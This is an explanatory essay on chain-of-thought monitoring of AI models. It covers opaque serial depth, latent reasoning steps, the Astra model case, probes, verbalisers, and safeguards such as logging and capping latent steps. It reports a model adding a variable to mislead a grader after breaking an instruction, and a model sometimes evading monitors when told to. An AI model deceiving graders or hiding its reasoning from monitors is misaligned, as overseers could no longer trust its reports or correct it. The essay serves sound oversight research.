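Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument holds that long enough serial reasoning has to pass through the text, which isn't very informative without some idea of how long is long enough. To make the argument more precise, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind introduce opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define it as the length of the longest chain of dependent computation that never passes through a readable output.

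Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure unwritten reasoning by circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory, rather than by the more obvious number of layers, because it's often unclear what should count as a layer. A circuit breaks a computation into small operations, called gates, that take at most two numbers each. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that run in parallel don't add depth, so adding eight numbers takes a depth of three: four additions, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

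They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second needs a multiplication, two levels of addition to sum four products, and an activation function, for a depth of 4. The output needs a multiplication and two levels of addition, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

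A language model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through its computation that avoids readable tokens, treating all the passes in a response as one large circuit. In an ordinary transformer, such a path can go up through the layers or across to later positions by attention, but it can't go back down, because only the written token returns to the bottom layer. A response of 10,000 tokens therefore has about the same opaque serial depth as a single pass. A latent step returns an internal state to the bottom layer instead of a token, so the path can go through the layers again.

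Depth grows slowly as ordinary models get bigger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662, about 2.6 times as much, for the one with 27 billion.

They also give a theoretical reason to care about the number. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems, including a standard form of planning. But these results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't establish the depth at which a given model could plan a given crime without writing out its reasoning.

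### Which outputs count as readable

The result depends heavily on which outputs count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the judgement of whoever does the calculation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

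- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The output can only be a token that the model learned in pretraining, or a marker with a plain meaning, such as "end of text".
- The developers have not changed the model so that it treats those tokens as some other kind of data.

They add that training must not pass gradients back through the output, since this would gradually turn the output into whatever is useful to the next layers. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

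The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to turn hidden states into long passages of text and another to turn the text back into nearly the same hidden states. Everything between two passes would be text, but that text could be an arbitrary code for the hidden states.

Here is how the rule treats several designs.

| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought of any length | One pass |
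| Written chain of thought that training has made hard to read | One pass |
| Model trained to do several reasoning steps in one pass | One pass |
| Looped transformer that repeats its whole stack | One pass × number of loops |
| Soft embeddings or hidden-state feedback | One pass × number of latent steps |
| Invented tokens with no human meaning | One pass × number of steps that use them |

The second row is deliberate, because a developer can apply the rule in advance only if the rule doesn't depend on what training later does to the text. Low NLS depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but a monitor may still be unable to follow them.

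Selective Latent Thinking is harder to classify because its latent vectors encode drafted words that an operator could log. Sheffield and colleagues would probably still count the step as opaque. They classify a step that way when a model samples several tokens and adds their vectors together, because pretraining did not include such inputs. For Selective Latent Thinking, their rule may be stricter than oversight needs, provided the logged drafts are reliable.

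### Counting latent steps

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the NLS depth of one pass as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (the length of the hidden-state vector) and S is the number of tokens in the context. Take a model with 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 32,768 tokens. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer contributes:

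- 36 for three sums over the width, at 12 levels each
- 14 for a sum over the feed-forward block, which is four times as wide
- 7 for a sum over an attention head of 128 numbers
- 15 for a sum over all positions in the context
- 8 for smaller operations

The total is 80 per layer and 3,840 for the whole pass. Doubling the width would add only 192, and doubling the context would add only 48. A latent step adds another 3,840.

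The next table applies Sheffield and colleagues' rule to this 48-layer model, using some latent-step counts from real gates. They found no open-source chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

| Latent steps | Where the number comes from | NLS depth | Relative to 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Illustration | 15,360 | 0.9 times |
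| 7 | Switch, correct solutions that used latent mode | 26,880 | 1.6 times |
| 20 | Illustration | 76,800 | 4.5 times |
| 41 | LaTER, average in its training data | 157,440 | 9.3 times |
| 512 | SwiReasoning, the most its longest chain could contain | 1,966,080 | 116 times |

The figure of 17,000 is the highest value observed, and nobody has shown that models below it are safe or that models above it are unsafe. But it does show how much even a sparing gate differs from the models on which researchers have tested CoT monitoring.

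Multiplying by the number of latent steps also slightly undercounts the path's depth, because the path includes one more pass after the last latent step, which reads the vector and writes the next token. Four latent steps therefore take five passes and give a depth of 19,200, which is already above 17,000.

### Does a written token reset the count?

Gated models alternate between latent and written stretches, so one might hope that each written token starts the count again. Suppose the 48-layer model takes four latent steps, writes one token and takes four more latent steps. With a reset, the depth would be 15,360. Tracing the path gives twice that:

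1. The path climbs all 48 layers in each of the first four passes, and each resulting vector enters the next pass at the bottom.
2. The fifth pass receives the fourth vector and writes the token. A path that climbs to the top of this pass ends there, because the token is readable.
3. Attention provides a way around the token. In its first layer, the fifth pass stores values computed from the fourth vector, and the sixth pass reads them in its own first layer. The path can cross over at the bottom of the stack.
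4. The path then climbs all 48 layers of the sixth pass, which is the first latent step of the second run, and continues through the other three.

That makes eight full climbs, or 30,720. The written token doesn't reset the count, and neither would a hundred, as long as later passes can attend to the stored states. Sheffield and colleagues conclude the same about models that write tokens in parallel with a latent state, because the long path through the latent state is still there.

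The depth therefore depends on the total number of latent steps in the context, no matter how thinly they are spread. If a gate made one step in every hundred latent, a chain of 10,000 steps would contain 100 latent steps and have a depth of 384,000.

To reset the count, the program would have to discard the stored states and rebuild them from the written text alone. Discarding only the states from latent steps would not be enough, because later written steps have already attended to them. Some agents do something similar when they run out of context, by writing a summary and continuing from it. After a reset, the model would lose any conclusion it reached in latent steps and never wrote down. Resetting would take extra computation and might lower accuracy, but it would force the model to write down whatever its later steps need.

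### Why depth is only an upper bound

The published depths are upper bounds, because nobody can search every possible circuit for the shallowest one. Researchers find one circuit that works and report its depth, which depends on how hard they try and on what they let a gate do. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automatic calculator. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to do more work and get 1,922 for the model's 26 layers, with 73 for each of the 22 local-attention layers and 79 for each of the 4 global ones. They recommend that a developer with a secret architecture report its depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated the same way.

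Depth is also an upper bound for a reason that matters more for oversight. Information could travel along a long path, but training may not have taught the model to send any.

SwiReasoning's longest chain was at least 98.7% written, yet on the 48-layer model its latent steps could give a depth of nearly two million. Those steps pass on soft embeddings, which are blends of token embeddings, and Wu and colleagues found that models mostly follow the top token in such blends. If that holds here, printing the top token at each latent step would recover most of what the step passed on, and most of the "opaque" path would be close to readable. The same seems true of many of ThinkRouter's latent steps, where one token can have more than 90% of the weight.

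Switch uses hidden-state feedback, which could carry much more information, but replacing its latent vectors with random ones barely changed its score on unselected problems. CODI's six latent steps nearly matched written reasoning on grade-school arithmetic with GPT-2, so they probably carry a solution. NLS depth counts each kind of step as one more pass. It is useful for comparing architectures, but among gated models it mostly counts latent steps and doesn't measure what they contain.

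Depth can also make a model look safer than it is, because a wide model does a lot in parallel within one pass and some harmful acts need little serial reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses the change when agents switch from exchanging text to exchanging hidden states, if each agent already has a high depth. They also say the measure can make a model look less safe than it is, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gets a high figure because of a long series of operations that involve very little computation.

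The most defensible use of the measure is therefore to rule out hidden long serial reasoning. If the depth is low, the model has to use the text to work out any plan that needs long serial reasoning. A high depth gives no such assurance, and only experiments can show how the model uses its greater capacity for unwritten reasoning.

### What models can do without writing

The most direct experiment is to forbid written reasoning and measure what the model can still do, which is called its no-CoT capability. This capability can rise even when the model's depth stays the same, for example when developers train a model to do in one forward pass what used to take several written steps.

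No-CoT capability is hard to measure accurately. A model told to answer immediately might not use its full abilities, so the score could be too low. Fine-tuning it on similar questions would help, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that heavy fine-tuning may teach the model new skills and make the score too high. Developers also can't take the measurement until they have already paid to train the model.

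Unwritten reasoning is harder to define for gated models. If a test forbids written reasoning but allows latent steps, the score depends on how many steps the gate triggers. Forbidding latent steps as well would exclude the ability that worries overseers. For monitoring, it makes sense to allow latent steps, since the monitor can't read them, and to report how many the model took.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, looked at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. They tracked no-CoT capability and CoT controllability (how well a model can control what its written reasoning looks like) as proxies for monitorability.

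No-CoT reasoning improved with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(t)),

where p(t) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over n tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Some architectural changes also improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

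The finding about reinforcement learning differs from OpenAI's results in March 2026. OpenAI found that reasoning models were poor at controlling their written reasoning, which it considered good news. In two families of open-weight models, controllability rose somewhat with size but fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The two findings may not conflict, since they could involve different models and kinds of training, but OpenAI's results no longer support the hope that more training will keep written reasoning hard to control.

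The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though they call both proxies imperfect. Neither measures monitorability directly, because neither involves a monitor trying to catch anything. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control its text on request may never do so unprompted.

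The perplexity result still matters for gates. If a better base model can do more in one pass, it can probably do more in one latent step. Twenty latent steps in next year's model could then replace more written reasoning than twenty in this year's, even if the gate and the depth of a pass stay the same.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique OpenAI had used to improve its new model would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, in which a looped transformer repeats layers before it produces each token. Hashim (2026) describes the reaction in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst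 development for AI security/safety to date".

A looped model still writes every token of its chain of thought, so recurrent depth is not a per-step gate. Even a confidence-based exit, such as Ouro's, controls how long the model computes, not whether it writes. Astra therefore provides evidence about what may happen when a model gets more internal depth, but only indirect evidence about what happens when reasoning steps go unwritten.

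Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Doubling the depth of a 48-layer model raises it from 3,840 to 7,680, while twenty latent steps raise it to 76,800.

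The comparison should not be too reassuring, partly because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the models just before Astra may have been shallower. If GPT-5.6 Sol had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's, then Astra is three times as deep as Sol, the model it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues consider a twofold or threefold increase possible.

Second, Pachocki's statement leaves open whether the figure is for one token or for a whole response. For most transformers the two are about the same, but some looped designs are an exception. Geiping and colleagues proposed saving memory by having different loops share storage. Suppose a model runs eight loops but has room for the stored states of only four. Loop 5 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, so the next token's loop 1 reads a state from loop 5. The path has gone from a late loop to an early one without passing through a token.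 This can happen again at each new token, adding about four loops each time, so after 1,000 tokens the path would be about 4,000 loops long, although no token had more than eight. Nothing in Pachocki's statement implies that Astra works this way, but the statement alone doesn't rule it out.

An essay on the Astra reports, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, endorses the argument that effective depth is what matters, so running 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. It might even be slightly easier, because the repeated layers share weights. The essay also raises the worry that OpenAI might have trained the model to use many loops and limited the number afterwards. The depth reported for the current settings would then be a poor guide to what the model could do with a different setting.

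### Did the architecture make Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI's system card for Astra shows that monitorability fell. Under ordinary conditions, the model scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, however, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

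The system card also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment, and that may be right. But if the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, a less monitorable model would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

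OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability to greater capability, not to recurrent depth or to any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

A deeper model may need less text because it can do more serial work before each token, and a more capable model may need less because it does more with the same depth. The length of a model's chains of thought can't show which of these is the cause, and either would leave a monitor with less to read. Both can be true at once, since OpenAI's lifecycle study lists lower perplexity and some architectural changes as causes of better reasoning without a chain of thought.

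The evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation is somewhat better. According to Forkast, the system card puts Astra's CoT controllability at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. The lifecycle study links controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and architecture to reasoning without a CoT. So some of the change in Astra probably came from how OpenAI trained it. This doesn't show that the architecture was harmless, because a model that can control its CoT and also needs less of it is harder to monitor than a model with only one of those abilities.

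A fair test would compare two models with the same training data and about the same overall ability, one looped and one not, and measure how well a monitor does on each. If the monitor did worse on the looped model, the architecture would be responsible for at least that difference.

If a twofold or threefold increase in depth was enough to make Astra noticeably harder to monitor, then a gate that adds dozens of passes through informative latent vectors should cause serious concern. If Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it was more capable, the change is little evidence about gates, but it does mean that the written part of a gated model's reasoning will also become less informative as models improve.

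### What developers could disclose

Outsiders are arguing about Astra with one number from a social media post and a system card. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is an attempt to give them more to work with. It asks companies to do three things:

- **Report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.** The report would give the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It would include internal prototypes, since a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it has scaled it up.
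- **Share evidence about monitorability.** Companies would test whether models can be brought to reason without showing it in their chains of thought. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish what they find, perhaps every six months.
- **Publish a policy.** It would explain which architectures the company considers risky, what evidence would change its mind, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

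Redwood suggests that outside evaluators could interview a company's employees, who would also have a way to tell the evaluators about false statements. This would protect trade secrets, since the company would not have to show anyone its architecture, but the approach depends on employees knowing the facts and being willing to contradict their employer.

The proposal also includes a way to separate the effects of architecture from those of capability. Companies would measure both overall ability and no-CoT ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models have historically gained 6 points of no-CoT ability for every 10 points of overall ability. If a new model gains 10 points overall and 6 without written reasoning, its no-CoT ability has grown about as much as its general improvement would predict. If it gains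 10 points overall and 12 without written reasoning, something about its design or training favours unwritten reasoning. Comparing Astra with its predecessors in this way would make one of the two explanations much more plausible, though it would not prove which is right.

A single depth figure would not be enough for a gated model, because its depth varies with the question and the threshold. An ordinary transformer's depth is nearly fixed once its developers choose the architecture, but an operator can get more latent steps from ThinkRouter by lowering its threshold, without retraining. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth that occurs in practice the most important figure, and suggest that the greatest depth at which the model still performs well could also be informative. For a gated model, that would mean reporting the number of latent steps per response at the settings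 in use and at the loosest settings that still give good answers.

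## Recovering oversight of unwritten steps

The number of latent steps limits how much reasoning could go unread. An overseer with access to the model's internals can also use a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) to look for signs of a behaviour, or a verbaliser to turn latent vectors back into text. Most tests of these tools involve ordinary models or models whose reasoning is entirely latent, so they are indirect evidence about gated models.

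### A hint test with and without written reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One answers directly, one writes out its reasoning, and two reason in latent steps, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT. The tasks are math word problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice common-sense questions from ECQA.

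The monitor had to detect reliance on a hint, a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. The researchers ran each question with and without the hint. A run counted as relying on the hint if the model gave the suggested answer with it and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

The hint always gave the correct answer. A model rarely arrives at a particular wrong answer by itself, so with wrong hints a monitor could do well just by checking whether the answer matched the hint. With a correct hint of 60, a model that answers 60 may have copied the hint or solved the problem.

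The released latent models didn't exploit the hints on GSM8K. CODI's accuracy actually fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the hint gave the right answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all four versions to use hints and saved copies along the way, so that they could compare monitors at different rates of reliance. They tested four kinds of monitor:

- **Answer matching** flags every answer that equals the hint.
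- **A prompted language model** reads the written reasoning and judges whether the hint steered it.
- **A fine-tuned language model** learns from labelled runs to classify the visible text, with or without decoded latent steps.
- **A probe** learns from labelled runs to classify the hidden states at the answer tokens.

The score is AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random run with hint reliance above a random run without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Each cell below gives the average on the training dataset, then the average on an unfamiliar one (SVAMP for maths, SIQA for questions). The "logit lens" passes each latent vector through the model's output layer and lists the most likely tokens.

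| Task and monitor | Direct answer | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: answer matching | 0.74 → 0.67 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.63 → 0.62 |
| Maths: prompted model | – | 0.88 → 0.87 | – | – |
| Maths: fine-tuned, visible text | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.81 → 0.78 |
| Maths: fine-tuned, with logit lens | – | – | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| Maths: fine-tuned, with SIM-CoT decoder | – | – | – | 0.83 → 0.74 |
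| Maths: probe | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Questions: answer matching | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.63 |
| Questions: prompted model | – | 0.67 → 0.62 | – | – |
| Questions: fine-tuned, visible text | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
| Questions: fine-tuned, with logit lens | – | – | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Questions: fine-tuned, with SIM-CoT decoder | – | – | – | 0.80 → 0.63 |
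| Questions: probe | 0.94 → 0.88 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.91 → 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

In maths, reading the written reasoning worked about as well as probing, because the text often contradicted the answer. In one run, the model calculated 80 and then answered 60. Mismatches like this appeared in 79% of runs where the model relied on a hint and 4% of the others. For the latent models, adding the logit lens output made up most of the difference.

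On the common-sense questions, written reasoning did little to help the monitor. A model can usually find a plausible argument for whichever option the hint favours, and mismatches appeared in only 26% of runs with hint reliance and 7% of runs without it. When the researchers created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the fine-tuned monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

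Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was latent. This conclusion fits the familiar data better than the unfamiliar data. On the new common-sense questions, the trained monitors' scores fell by 0.14 to 0.25 on the latent models and by 0.04 to 0.06 on the other two models, and the SIM-CoT probe did about as well as guessing.

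### What the probe may be reading

Probes on the answer tokens did best in most cases. Those positions can attend to the question, the hint and every reasoning step, written or latent, so the probe doesn't need to locate the step where the hint took effect. It relied mostly on the answer token itself. When the researchers limited the monitors to the reasoning steps in maths, reading text mostly worked better for the written version and probing worked better for the latent ones. Scores were generally lower on the common-sense questions.

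The choice of hint may also have made the probe's task easier. When the model gives the suggested answer, the label depends only on whether the model would have got the question wrong without the hint. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising hard questions, without detecting the hint's influence. On the direct-answer maths model, the fine-tuned text monitor saw only the hinted question and the answer, and it scored 0.87. Answer matching scored 0.74, so the question probably helps a lot in predicting the label. Monitors might not have a similar clue when the model has a hidden motive.

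The models were small and the problems short, with reference solutions averaging two or three steps. Fine-tuning had also taught the models to follow hints, and a behaviour learned this way may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally. The probes needed labelled examples, which came from rerunning each question without the hint. There may be no such simple way to get labels for a rare plan to deceive an overseer. The study also did not test whether further training could teach a latent model to evade the probe.

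Ferreira and colleagues leave hybrids of written and latent reasoning to future work, but part of their method should carry over easily. A gated model still writes its answers and commands as tokens, so an overseer can probe those tokens whatever the gate did earlier, though the probe's accuracy would need retesting.

### Decoding arithmetic from latent steps

Before decoding latent steps, it makes sense to check whether the model uses them. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with Coconut and CODI, then ended the latent phase after zero to five of its six steps. On two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

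They also trained models on the same data to answer in three modes (directly, with written reasoning or with latent reasoning). On the logic tests, the latent mode did no better than answering directly, or differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so an overseer loses little when steps like these go unread. On GSM8K, however, the models needed some of their latent steps.

For those arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for a complete correct solution among the ten most likely tokens at each latent step. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The decoded steps included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

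When the search could take the starting numbers from the question, it found a correct solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. Without those numbers, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, because their latent steps mostly encoded results and not the numbers that produced them. Solutions taken from other problems matched only 2% to 8% of the time, so the search wasn't matching solutions indiscriminately.

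A second method works without a known solution. It starts with a guessed step, such as 10 × 3 = 30, then changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as predicted. If the 10 becomes 12, the 30 should become 36. On GPT-2 trained with Coconut, it verified a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower.

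This is a problem for oversight because overseers often most want to see the reasoning behind a wrong answer. A failed decoding could still serve as a warning sign. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to decode because each step has a result that the decoder can recognise and check, whereas a thought such as "leave this out of the report" has no such result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that their models learned latent reasoning from written solutions, so models that learn it during pretraining may be harder to decode.

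### Verbalisers that write fluent explanations

A list of likely tokens is hard to read for anything more complicated than arithmetic. SIM-CoT's decoder writes out whole steps, but on the common-sense questions it produced the same uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every latent vector.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a more general kind of verbaliser. Anthropic researchers introduced them in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns a hidden state h into a written explanation. The second, R, tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that explanation alone. Training minimises the average of

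‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Reconstruction quality is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average hidden state. If guessing the average has an error of 1.0 and the NLA has an error of 0.3, the quality is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An NLA's explanations can reveal things a model never writes. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added the variable "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's text never mentioned. In another test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, converted the difference into a vector and added it to the model's hidden state. The rhyme the model was planning changed about half the time, so the explanation had captured something the model was using.

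But NLAs also produce made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares claims from four publicly released NLAs with the text the models were processing. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. When the researchers trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

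These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a claim can be missing from the text and still describe the model's state correctly. The explanations were also informative enough that another model, given only an explanation, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues reduced the number of unsupported claims by training the second model to recover hidden states from noisy copies, using the explanation as a guide.

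*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that training rewards an explanation for helping to reconstruct the vector, whether or not the explanation is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an extreme case in which a natural language autoencoder that started from implausible statements reconstructed hidden states nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

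*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to test whether a true explanation fits a hidden state better than a similar false one. The true explanation fitted better than explanations of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. It fitted better than a version with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance.

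Overseers often need that kind of distinction, for example between "the agent plans to report the error" and "the agent plans to hide the error", which differ by one word. Denamganaï used one released NLA and tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation, so claims about plans remain untested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs on hidden states from ordinary text. Hidden states from latent steps, where the model processes a blended or fed-back vector, may look quite different, and the verbaliser would produce a fluent explanation either way. An NLA for a gated model would probably need training and testing on that model's latent steps.

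### Representation and detection

A monitor may decode reasoning steps accurately and still fail to recognise bad behaviour. In the security study by Li and colleagues, probes detected whether the model's reasoning had identified a vulnerability, traced data flow or assessed how exploitable the flaw was, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98. But the labels recorded only whether these steps were present, not whether they were correct. Text classifiers did about as well as the probes.

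Even with the reference answer, the language-model jury in the same study labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people with the same material agreed moderately (κ = 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), while the jury's κ with either person was only about 0.15. The material therefore contained useful evidence that the jury failed to use. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* argues that, in general, information about the output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, because the monitor must also extract it and interpret it well.

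A probe on latent steps could run into the same problem. It might detect that an agent is representing a rule about customer consent without showing whether the agent is about to follow the rule or break it. To tell which, developers would need to train and test the probe on both kinds of case. Ferreira and colleagues trained on the behaviour itself, so their probe results are more relevant to monitoring than a high score for detecting a topic.

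### Safeguards for the gate itself

A gate lets overseers record its choices and override them. The case for using these options as safeguards is mostly theoretical, although researchers have tried parts of them for other purposes.

| Measure | What researchers have tried | What is only reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Log every switch and its signal | Printing the top tokens of soft embeddings | A monitor with the log catches more misbehaviour |
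| Cap latent steps | Capping switches in SwiReasoning; ending latent reasoning early | A cap keeps important reasoning in text |
| Rerun with the gate forced to text | Comparing accuracy with latent mode on and off | Differences between runs expose hidden behaviour |
| Test monitorability with the gate on | Hint tests on written and fully latent models | The same tests give reliable results for gated models |

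A useful log would record each latent step's position, confidence value, threshold and vector, along with the token the model would otherwise have written. For a soft embedding, ten token IDs and ten weights may be enough to record the vector. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, or about 4 megabytes for 500 latent steps. The log should also mark any printed token that the model never received, which occurs in SeLaR's transcripts. Reviewers could use the log to see that a long unwritten stretch came just before a risky action, though not to learn what a hidden state means.

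A cap should count latent steps across the whole context, because written tokens don't reset the model's opaque serial depth. In the 48-layer example, a cap of three would keep the depth within the range that Sheffield and colleagues found in open-source models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results suggest that a cap would reduce accuracy only slightly on some logic tasks but more on arithmetic. But even one latent step can hide a decision, so an operator might also ban latent steps just before commands that delete data or change permissions.

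Forcing the gate to text is easy for methods that need no training, since the operator only has to turn latent mode off. A model trained to use latent steps may behave oddly without them. The comparison also needs many runs, because sampling alone can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 6% of gated runs and 2% of written runs. With n runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

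√((0.06 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.98) / n).

With about 190 runs of each kind, the 4-point difference would be twice its standard error. Even then, the written runs would show how the model reasons when it has to write, which might not be how it reasoned in the latent runs. If both kinds of run break the rule equally often, the reasons could still have been hidden in the latent steps.

Testing monitorability with the gate on is the most direct of the four measures. Developers could give a monitor the same hint questions with the gate on and off, and compare how often it detects the hint's influence. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show how to interpret such results when the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. Let R be the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused, and T the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags. The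 monitor's detection rate for answers the hint really caused then lies between

max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) and min(1, T / R).

If the hint raises the rate of the hinted answer from 25% to 85%, R is about 0.71. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of hinted answers with the gate off and 50% with it on. Its true detection rate is between 72% and 100% with the gate off, and between 29% and 71% with it on. Leaving aside sampling error, the gate has made the hint's influence harder to detect, because the ranges don't overlap. Smaller differences in flag rates would often be inconclusive. A gate may also change how readily the model follows hints, so developers should measure R separately for each setting.

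Developers could also use confidence to reduce hidden computation. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to stop its forward passes early on tokens that are easy to predict, leaving fewer layers for unwritten reasoning. The paper predicts that models would then write more of their reasoning and become easier to monitor.

### Training text to reveal more

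Developers can also train a model to put more useful information in its text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps predict the model's output. For each prompt x, the model produces n attempts, each with reasoning z and output o. The reward for attempt i is

r(i) = (1 / |o(i)|) × [log P(o(i) | x, z(i)) − log((1/n) × Σ P(o(i) | x, z(k)))],

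where |o(i)| is the length of the output in tokens and the sum covers the reasoning from all n attempts. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after reasoning from the other attempts.

Suppose an output of one token has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the output.

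Training focuses on the least informative chains of thought. A second term in the training objective penalises changes in how the model gets from a given chain of thought to an output, which discourages it from developing a code that only it can interpret. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy or evade a particular monitor.

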